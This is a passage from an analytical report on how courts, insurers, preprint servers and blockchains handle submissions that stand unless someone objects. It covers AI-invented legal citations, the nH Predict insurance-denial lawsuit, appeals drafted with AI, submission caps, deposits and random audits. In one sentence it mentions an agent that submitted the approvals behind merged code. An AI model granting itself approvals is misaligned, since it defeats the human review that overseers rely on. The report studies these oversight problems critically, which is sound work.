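| The judge signs the order | The judge, before signing | Two of the seven become part of the court's reasoning |
| Shahid asks for permission to appeal | Shahid | She points out the two fictitious cases |
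| Lynch files her appeal brief | Shahid; the appeal judges | Lynch ignores the point, and 11 of her 15 citations are fictitious or irrelevant |
| The appeals court rules, 30 June 2025 | | It cancels the order and requires a new hearing |

The opinion mentions no objection in the trial court to the seven cases before the judge signed the order. Shahid's side may have missed them or lacked time to check them before the hearing. Shahid had no automatic right to appeal the signed order, so she had to persuade a higher court to hear her appeal, which it agreed to do on 18 July 2024 (Court of Appeals of Georgia, *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024).

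Shahid could easily have lost on appeal too. Nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law. The invented cases rebutted that presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If the order had misdescribed two real cases, her argument would have been harder.

The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed, and awarded the money to Shahid. One of the invented citations in Lynch's brief had supported a request that Shahid pay her legal fees. Shahid's objection succeeded, but twenty months after she first asked the court to reopen the divorce, she had won only the right to another hearing.

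### Debt cases without a defence

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a *default judgment*, a ruling made without hearing the other side. Default judgments are common in debt collection lawsuits, where a bank or a company that has bought old debts sues a borrower. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that Americans faced up to 4.7 million of these lawsuits in 2022. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that filings kept rising in 2025.

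In Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. Most people sued over a debt can't afford a lawyer, and in many states they must file a formal written answer by a tight deadline rather than simply appear in court (The Journalist's Resource). Some don't recognise the name of the company that bought their debt. After a court rules against them, the company may be able to take money from their wages or bank accounts. In Massachusetts, unpaid judgments grow by 12% a year. One critic told the Boston broadcaster GBH (2026) that whoever decides a case there usually "just sort of rubber stamps it" if the defendant is absent.

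California requires more. Since 2014 debt buyers have had to document each claim, and researchers at the Debt Collection Lab found that the law reduced default judgments for at least a few years. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, list what the Los Angeles court now reviews:

- The amount requested is no more than the original complaint asked for.
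- A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Someone with knowledge of the records has sworn to them.
- The records support the balance, the debtor's address and the date of the last payment.
- The company sued within four years of that payment.
- The records show every sale of the debt since the original lender gave up on it.

This review is substantive but hurried. The court's lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each case, and a file runs to about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues had law students, trained by a practising lawyer, recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% should have had a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

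The court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so at four minutes each it spends about 2,000 hours on them, roughly one person's working year. The students took 14 minutes per case. At that pace the court would need about three and a half people, which doesn't seem like many for the largest trial court in the country.

None of this is evidence about AI, because the researchers did not test whether AI had written any of the filings in the audited cases, which date from 2023 and 2024. They mention only that lawsuits may keep rising as debt buyers use AI to file more of them. For this they cite Shah and Levy, whose data come from federal courts, although most debt suits are filed in state courts. Pew links the rise in 2025 to inflation and record household debt. The Stanford findings from Santa Clara make some AI drafting plausible, so AI-made debt filings are a risk, but they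 are not yet a documented problem.

AI may also change less here than elsewhere, because a company suing thousands of people over similar debts could already fill in a template easily. A false balance or an omitted sale of the debt would do more harm than an invented precedent, since a routine debt claim depends on records of who owes what. Charlotin's database probably wouldn't include such an error, because an absent defendant can't point it out.

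### Fines and certificates

Penalties for lawyers have grown. Oregon's Court of Appeals set penalties of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation, and a federal court in Oregon applied those amounts in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The lead lawyer had filed 15 fake citations and eight fake quotations, which came to $15,500 (ComplexDiscovery), and costs brought the total to about $110,000. Payments are usually far lower. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, 158 recorded a payment above a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction such as suspension.

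In April 2026 Charlotin told NPR that cases were still increasing despite the higher penalties, in a report carried by OPB as *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). His later counts show a decline that began around then. He mostly credits the models, but fear of sanctions may also have contributed. Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and often little money, could test this. If sanctions caused the decline, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster.

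Judges also reduce penalties for people who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency is sensible once a fake is discovered, because it saves the opponent and the judge time. But it weakens the incentive to check beforehand, since a lawyer can wait to see whether anyone notices and then apologise.

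Some courts want filers to vouch for their citations in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, the court that decided *Fletcher*, considered a certification rule for its whole region but declined to adopt one. A certificate could help people who don't know that AI invents cases, and it makes it harder for filers to plead ignorance later. But the clerk can only check that the certificate is there. Lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, and a lawyer who signs without reading the cases can sign a certificate without reading them too.

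### Automatic checks

Software can look up a citation before anyone relies on it. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. If courts ran every filing through a similar tool, the formal check would cover whether the cited cases exist, and the opponent would no longer have to discover that one was missing. Courts shouldn't automatically reject filings the tool flags, because free collections are incomplete, so a missing case may be real.

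To test harder checks, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, put errors into half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court rulings. An AI agent built on GPT-5 could search legal databases before deciding which citations were wrong. According to their *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the agent caught every non-existent case, 97% of the citations that paired one case's name with another's location, and 84% of misdescribed rulings. It caught only 18% of wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often omit the official ones. The research paper gives a higher figure for page numbers, 53%, but they were the hardest errors to catch there too.

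The agent also raised many false alarms. The paper reports that it caught 84.4% of all errors and had an F1 score of 55%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, so these figures imply that only about two in five warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. An ordinary brief would contain fewer errors, so an even smaller share of warnings would be correct. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5. Still, a clerk could check a warning that a case doesn't exist with a quick search, but would have to read the ruling to check a warning that it had been misdescribed.

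For debt cases, Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each of the California requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They had 66 law students review cases, some with the assistant and some without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took about a quarter less time. They also caught 17 of 18 excessive claims, compared with 11 for the others.

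The assistant made less difference to claims that should have failed outright. Students using it rejected nine of 11, and those without it rejected eight. The court, by contrast, had rejected none of the six such claims in a random sample of requests. The unaided students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. They also wrongly found a fatal defect in 18% of the sound claims, and the assistant halved that rate. A court that can't yet use such a tool could start with the checklist and more time per case.

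## Automated health insurance denials that stand unless appealed

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the refusal stands unless the patient or their doctor appeals. The insurer is the submitter, and the person who has to object is often ill. Many insurers now use algorithms somewhere in these decisions. The best public figures come from Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. It is the private form of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people.

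### Prior authorization and where algorithms enter

*Prior authorization* is an insurer's approval before treatment. A doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy nonprofit KFF, reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need this approval for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14. They can also review care that has already begun and stop paying for it.

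Prior authorization can prevent waste. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires it for only a few services. One of these is repeated non-emergency ambulance transport, where the requirement saved about $650 million over four years.

An algorithm can approve routine requests, recommend a refusal, or predict how long a patient will need care. Software that only approves requests can't wrongly refuse anyone. A prediction is harder to classify, because it may influence a refusal that a doctor signs. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began testing AI and other technology in prior authorization for selected services, including nerve stimulators and some wound treatments, in six states.

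### The stages of appeal

The route depends on whether the insurer has refused a treatment or is about to stop paying for care such as a stay in a nursing facility:

| Stage | Refused treatment | Coverage about to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The insurer reconsiders | A Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), which is independent of the insurer, reviews the decision |
| 2 | An independent reviewer working for Medicare | The same QIO reconsiders |
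| 3 | An administrative law judge | An administrative law judge |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | The Medicare Appeals Council |
| 5 | A federal court, if enough money is at stake | A federal court, if enough money is at stake |

If the insurer upholds its refusal of a treatment, it must send the case to the independent reviewer, so one objection is enough to get an outside opinion. The patient's doctor can make that objection, which helps people too ill to do it themselves.

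Patients in a nursing facility have much less time. They should get a notice at least two days before coverage ends, and they usually have to contact the QIO by noon the day before. The facility must give every patient this notice, but only those who appeal get a detailed explanation, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Patients therefore have to decide whether to object before seeing the full reasons. Anyone who stays on and then loses the appeal may owe the facility for the extra days.

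### What happens to 1,000 denials

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials to the insurer, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. For every 1,000 denials, that means:

- 885 draw no appeal.
- 115 go to appeal.
- 93 of the appeals succeed at least partly, and 22 fail.

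These figures cover all denials, not only those involving AI, so they can't show whether algorithms make refusals better or worse.

They do show how little an insurer risks by refusing. The chance that an objection defeats the decision, *q* in the model from the start of this report, is about 9%. If a treatment costs $10,000 and a reversal only makes the insurer pay what it already owed, refusing saves the insurer $9,070 on average. Insurers also have to consider regulators and members who may leave, but appeals alone don't deter much. KFF notes that one proposal in Congress would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often.

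The share of requests that an insurer denies is a poor guide to how often its members meet a refusal. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests and denials gives a rather different ranking:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

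UnitedHealth denied a larger share of requests than any other big insurer, but its denials per member were about the same as Humana's and Elevance's. This may be because UnitedHealth requires prior approval mainly for the services it is most likely to refuse. Centene had nearly three times as many denials per member, and 95.5% of appeals against its denials succeeded.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

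The 885 denials that nobody appealed may differ from the 115 that somebody did, so we can't conclude that four in five of all denials are wrong.

Appealed denials probably aren't representative of those that go unappealed. A doctor with a strong case has more reason to spend an afternoon on an appeal than a doctor who half expected the refusal, which would make the reversal rate among appeals higher than it would be for the other denials. But some patients give up because they are confused, exhausted or alone, and the sickest of them may have had the best claims, which would have the opposite effect. The appeal figures can't show how large either effect is.

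These figures also don't narrow the answer much. If all 885 unappealed denials were sound, appealing every denial would overturn only the 93, or 9% of the total. If all 885 would have been overturned on appeal, the figure would be 98%. If 20% of them would have been, that would add 177 for a total of 270, or 27%, which is a third of the headline rate but still more than a million denials a year.

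The selection of stronger cases for appeal doesn't fully explain reversal rates either. If it did, the rates would be highest where appeals are rarest. Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate of any insurer KFF lists, at 1.6% of denials, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51%, though it is an unusual insurer because it runs its own hospitals. In traditional Medicare, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. The services denied and the reviewers' habits evidently affect reversal rates too.

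A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer decided correctly on the file it had, though the patient still waited for care. A reversal can also be partial, as when an insurer that approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions agrees to 12.

Doctors could estimate the share of unappealed denials that were wrong by re-reviewing a random sample. Suppose independent doctors examined the full records for 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found that 30% of the patients should have had the treatment. The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Applied to the 885 unappealed denials, that rate gives about 266 wrong denials. Adding the 93 successful appeals gives 359 per 1,000, with a plausible range of roughly 320 to 400, or 32% to 40%, compared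 with 9% to 98% without the re-review.

The doctors should record separately whether the insurer's decision was right given the original paperwork, because missing documents and bad judgement need different remedies. They could also compare refusals that involved an algorithm with similar refusals that did not. Worledge and colleagues did much the same for defendants who never came to court when they rechecked debt judgments.

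### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about AI and denials concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

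#### What the plaintiffs allege

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. According to the plaintiffs, managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. They also allege that the company refused to show patients the tool's reports, and that when patients won an appeal, it immediately asked for new medical records so it could start the process again. If that is true, a successful objection may give a patient only a few more days.

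The complaint's most famous claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which Potter explains is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs give the figure "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but can't yet prove. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Together, these numbers mean that two patients in 1,000 appeal and roughly 1.8 of them win, which is almost no evidence about the other 998 denials.

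The 0.2% figure is also doubtful. The complaint's footnote for it cites a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage is 11.5%, more than 50 times as high, but it counts appeals to insurers and so probably leaves out appeals to QIOs, the usual route for someone in Lokken's position. The true rate for nursing-facility patients could be quite different from both figures.

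#### What UnitedHealth answers

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company called the allegations "unfounded". In its 2026 court filing, the company says about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. UnitedHealth Group says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

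The company does say that coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. Both sides could therefore be partly right. Coverage can end at each review, so a prediction that leads to an earlier review could also lead to an earlier denial, even if the physician never sees the prediction. That would depend on how strictly physicians judged the cases that reached them.

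#### What the court has decided

The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed and which documents UnitedHealth must produce, but not on whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that the patients had to finish the Medicare appeals process before they could sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) agreed that the requirement applied but waived it, reasoning that further appeals would be futile. It also held that federal Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims.

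Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement, but not its source code or data. The judge deferred deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions. She cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is better evidence than the reversal rate because it doesn't depend on who appealed. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase can't be attributed to the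 algorithm alone.

In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The company sought this defence because of how the plaintiffs propose to measure their losses. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure is the extra premium that members paid for a physician's decision they didn't get. This measure avoids the selection problem because nobody would have to work out which unappealed denials were wrong. A victory for the plaintiffs might therefore leave nH Predict's error rate unknown.

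Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, contains no decision on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. The court has since asked the parties to propose extensions, so both dates may be postponed.

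### A clinician before every denial, or a person on request

Lawmakers have tried two ways of keeping people involved in such decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in their reviews, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also take account of the patient's own history and circumstances instead of relying solely on group data.

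European law puts more weight on what happens after the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, for example because the person has explicitly consented, that person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits such decisions more widely but keeps these safeguards and adds a duty to tell people about the decision. Both laws are stricter about health data, for which an insurer would normally need explicit consent or a specific legal basis in the public interest, so the UK's relaxation matters less for health insurance denials than for loan refusals.

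Human review on request has the same weakness as Medicare appeals, because it happens only when someone objects. If people request review as often as Medicare Advantage members appeal, 885 out of 1,000 refusals will never reach a human. Under the Californian rule, a human would review all 1,000. Reviewing 4.1 million denials at 15 minutes each would occupy about 500 full-time clinicians, compared with about 60 for the appeals alone. Employing 500 clinicians doesn't seem excessive for a programme with 33 million members.

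But a rule that a clinician must decide can end up requiring only a clinician's signature. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the suit. If the allegation is true, doctors approved every denial without considering any patient's case, much as Bashi's merged code had valid approvals that an agent had submitted.

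The European laws deal with this problem more directly. Under the UK Act, a decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, an insurer couldn't avoid the rules just by having an employee confirm whatever its software predicted. California's approach would work better with a similar test, backed by records of how long each clinician spent on reviews and how often they disagreed with the software.

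SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The dispute over nH Predict is about whether that review was real.

### Appeals that AI drafts

Patients can also use AI to write their appeals. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable draft appeal letters from a patient's denial notice and medical details, and a general chatbot can do the same. This may cut the time needed to write a letter from an evening to a few minutes.

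There is no good evidence yet that chatbots have raised appeal rates. According to KFF, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so AI can't explain the early part of the increase. Between 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were spreading quickly, the rate slipped to 11.5%. The number of appeals still grew, from about 370,000 to about 470,000, because insurers issued more denials. Use of AI has grown a great deal since 2024, and the appeal rate may have changed too, but KFF's analysis ends that year.

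A service's own success rate wouldn't settle the question either, because its customers have chosen to appeal and some would have done so without it. A fairer test would offer the service to a random half of patients with a new denial and count how many in each half appealed and won.

If AI brings in more appeals, the reversal rate will become more informative. Suppose the 115 appeals per 1,000 denials doubled to 230 and the share that succeeded fell to 60%. Then 138 patients would win instead of 93, so 45 of the 115 additional appeals, or 39%, would have reversed denials that would otherwise have stood. Critics of the tools who looked only at the lower success rate might miss this and call the increase a flood of weak appeals.

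The tools will help least where deadlines are shortest. A patient in a nursing facility can start an appeal to a QIO by phone, so her main obstacles are understanding the notice, realising that she can challenge it and calling before noon, rather than writing the appeal.

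## Submission limits, deposits, random audits and AI reviewers

AI can help a patient write an appeal, but the patient still has to notice the denial in time. Institutions can also limit how much each person submits, require submitters to pay a deposit, audit a random sample of submissions, or have an AI review them all.

### Limits on submissions per person

Scientists use the website arXiv to share papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators look at each paper before it appears and can reject it if it lacks originality or falls short of scholarly standards. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions came with almost 9,000 support tickets.

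In October 2026 arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Until then, moderators had restricted only people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors take up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

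arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years.

Part of the increase may have come from a rule that the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, set to try to deal with AI. It required authors to submit their papers to arXiv before STOC's own deadline of 2 November. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, and arXiv's October total was 1,789 higher than September's. Many STOC authors would have used arXiv anyway, so the rule probably explains only some of the rise. Shorter waits for good papers would be better evidence that the cap works, since the cap is meant to share out moderators' time more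 fairly.

The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them, while someone who works alone can submit two. Fake accounts would be another way around the cap, but since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author.

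Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the moderators' time now determines how much science gets published each month. The first complaint seems fair, because a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. The second is less convincing, because limited moderator time was already delaying papers before the limit, which mainly changes whose papers have to wait.

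STOC chose a looser limit of five papers per author. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers argue that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding them, so they also publish every submission with its authors' names. An author must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and the organisers treat a paper without one as withdrawn. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

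The talk may be the best of these ideas. It takes an honest author perhaps an afternoon, and someone who doesn't understand the paper will find it hard to fake. Watching all 1,665 would take around 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. But the requirement is harder on people who present badly or are uncomfortable speaking English. STOC lets authors ask the committee's chair for an exception.

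Despite these rules, STOC received 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years and the 1,200 to 1,600 its organisers had expected. That count dates from before the video deadline, so withdrawals may reduce it. The number might have been higher without the rules, but a limit of five doesn't stop a newcomer from sending one paper. Publishing names doesn't deter everyone either, since a stranger to the field has much less reputation to lose than a professor.

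The machine learning conference ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, although fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. Its submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000, according to STOC's figures. A second, stricter rule allows each author to submit only one paper with no author qualified to review other submissions. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and ICLR accepted them at roughly half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors.

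That rule reduces the number of papers from people who don't review. It also gives newcomers a reason to list a qualified researcher who did no work on the paper, and ICLR says it is watching for such "gift authorships". A newcomer with two good papers and no senior co-author can submit only one. GitHub similarly limits how many pull requests one person can have open, which doesn't stop fifty people from sending one each.

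### Deposits and the checker's problem

A deposit lets people submit as much as they like, provided they put money at risk each time. The clearest examples come from blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. Having all those computers repeat every calculation is slow. An "optimistic rollup" therefore does the calculations elsewhere and posts the results to the main blockchain, which accepts them unless someone objects. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, describes the usual procedure:

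1. An operator puts down a deposit and posts a result.
2. Checkers have a fixed period, usually seven days, to challenge it. A challenger must also put down a deposit.
3. If nobody challenges the result, it stands and the operator gets the deposit back.
4. If somebody does, the main blockchain settles the dispute. An operator who was wrong loses the deposit, half of which goes to the challenger. A challenger who was wrong loses theirs.

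The system destroys the other half of the operator's deposit. Otherwise, an operator who feared discovery could challenge their own false result from a second account and recover the whole deposit.

This is review on objection with a penalty that the system can always collect and a reward for the objector. Its weakness is that the reward depends on there being some fraud to find. Suppose checking one result costs *c*, catching a fraud pays *R*, and a fraction *f* of results are fraudulent. A check then earns *fR* on average, so checking pays only when

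*fR* > *c*, or *f* > *c*/*R*.

If a check costs $5 and a catch pays $500, checking breaks even when 1% of results are fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, a checker who examined 1,000 results would spend $5,000 and earn $2,500, so a sensible checker would stop. Once nobody is checking, fraud becomes safe and more operators commit it, until the rate passes 1% and checking pays again. The rate should settle at about 1%. Researchers call this the "verifier's dilemma", because a system that worked perfectly would give nobody a reason to check it.

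The calculation assumes a single checker who always recognises fraud, always collects the reward and loses nothing when a fraud gets through. It also assumes that operators cheat whenever cheating pays. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) covers a more general case in which the checker can also lose money. If each missed fraud cost the checker $500, checking would become worthwhile at half the fraud rate, so fraud would settle at about 0.5%.

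Their model also predicts how much of the fraud succeeds. Suppose an operator gains $1,000 from an undetected fraud and loses the $500 deposit if caught. The checker then has to examine two-thirds of the results to make cheating unprofitable. A third of the frauds still get through, or about one result in 300. A deposit of $5,000 would lower the fraud rate to 0.1%, but the checker would examine only a sixth of the results, because there would be so little fraud to find. About one result in 1,200 would be an undetected fraud.

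Adding checkers makes false results more common in this model. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with a $1 million deposit, a $1 cost of checking and $1 billion to steal. About 0.9 results per million are false with one checker, and about 3.4 with twelve, because the checkers share any reward and each can leave the work to the others. The defendants in *Landberg*, who all missed the invented citations, had a similar reason to leave the checking to one another.

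One solution is to pay people for checking as well as for finding fraud. Landis suggests hiding small rewards that only someone who checks properly can find. Mamageishvili and Felten propose that the system randomly require checkers to post their own answers, which they could do only if they had done the calculation. A software company could similarly slip a few deliberately broken changes into the queue and pay reviewers who reject them, as long as it removed any that got through.

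The evidence for deposits is mostly theoretical. Landis noted in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not yet become a practical problem, because the main rollups had not opened the operator's role to outsiders. The model also leaves out some people's reasons to check, such as having their own money in the system.

Another advantage rollups have over patent offices and insurers is that a computer can repeat the disputed calculation and get a definite answer. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether an invention is obvious, so an honest applicant would risk losing the deposit. Even an applicant who was sure to get it back would need the money up front. A $10,000 deposit would be trivial for a drug company but too much for most people who file their own patent applications. Requiring deposits from objectors would be even worse in health insurance, because sick people would have to risk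 money to appeal.

Deposits look more promising for companies that submit in bulk. If each notice required a $5 deposit, a customer of the $29 copyright service Enforcity who sent 100 notices would have to put down $500. If WordPress.com rejected 86% of them, its overall rate, the customer would lose $430. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because a site that ignored a valid notice over a missing deposit could lose its protection from liability.

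### Random audits

An institution can also raise the chance of catching a bad submission by checking some itself. In the basic model, a bad submission pays when (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* is more than *k*. Setting the two sides equal and solving for *q* gives the chance of being caught at which it stops paying:

*q* = (*G* − *k*)/(*G* + *L*).

If nobody else objects and an audit always exposes a bad submission, *q* is simply the share of submissions that the institution audits. Take the earlier submission, which gains $1,000 if it stands and costs $120 to prepare. The last column shows what happens if auditors recognise only 70% of the bad submissions they examine:

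| Penalty | Audit rate needed | Rate needed if audits catch 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | Impossible |
| $250 | 70% | Impossible |
| $1,000 | 44% | 63% |
| $3,400 | 20% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 8% | 11% |

Without a penalty, the institution has to audit nearly everything, and even that fails if the auditors are only fairly good. With a $10,000 penalty, auditing 8% of submissions is enough, or 11% if the auditors are mediocre. Landis derives the same formula for random checks on rollups but leaves out the cost of submitting. If an operator could steal 24 times the deposit, the system would have to check 96% of results, so checking at random would save almost no work.

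Large penalties are dangerous when auditors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn 2% of the honest submissions they examine. With an 8% audit rate and a $10,000 penalty, the average cost to an honest submitter is only $16, but one in 625 loses $10,000 despite doing nothing wrong. Allowing appeals would help, but it would bring back some of the expense the audits were meant to save.

The USPTO has run random audits of trademarks for years. A US trademark registration lists the goods and services that the mark covers, grouped into classes. To keep the registration, the owner must periodically declare that the mark is still in use on everything listed, but normally has to show only one example per class. A company that registered a name for thirty kinds of clothing could therefore send a photograph of a hat and keep the whole registration, even if it no longer used the name on anything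 else. A glove maker who wanted the same name might wrongly believe it was taken.

In 2012 the office began a pilot in which it picked 500 registrations at random and asked the owners for proof of use on two more goods or services in each class. The owners of 51% of the registrations failed to provide it. They deleted the goods or services in question from 35% of the registrations and lost the other 16% altogether, in many cases because they never replied.

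A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the problem was clearly common. Complaints could not have shown this, because they come only from people who want a particular name and suspect its owner isn't using it. Not all of the owners had lied. Some may have misunderstood the declaration or gone out of business, and many were still using the mark on other goods.

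The pilot measured how often declarations were wrong but didn't test whether audits made later ones more honest. The office made the audits permanent in 2017, and since 2021 it has charged owners $250 per class if they delete goods after filing the declaration. If that fee were the only penalty, and a false claim were as profitable as the submission in the table, the office would have to audit 70% of declarations to deter such claims. Owners can also lose the whole registration, which is a much greater penalty for a valuable brand.

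The programme burdens honest trademark owners, who have to find old photographs and sometimes hire a lawyer. A large company has staff to handle the office's letters, but a small shop owner who overlooks one can lose the registration for a name the shop never stopped using.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could examine every submission for little more than the cost of computing. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) covers 3,109 pull requests that contained AI-written code. Its main comparison is limited to those on which reviewers commented without formally approving the pull request or requesting changes. Projects merged 127 of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed (45%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed (68%).

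This comparison of merge rates doesn't measure accuracy, because a good reviewer should stop bad changes. If 40 of 100 pull requests were faulty, a reviewer who missed every fault and let all 100 merge would have a higher merge rate than one who caught every fault and let only 60 merge.

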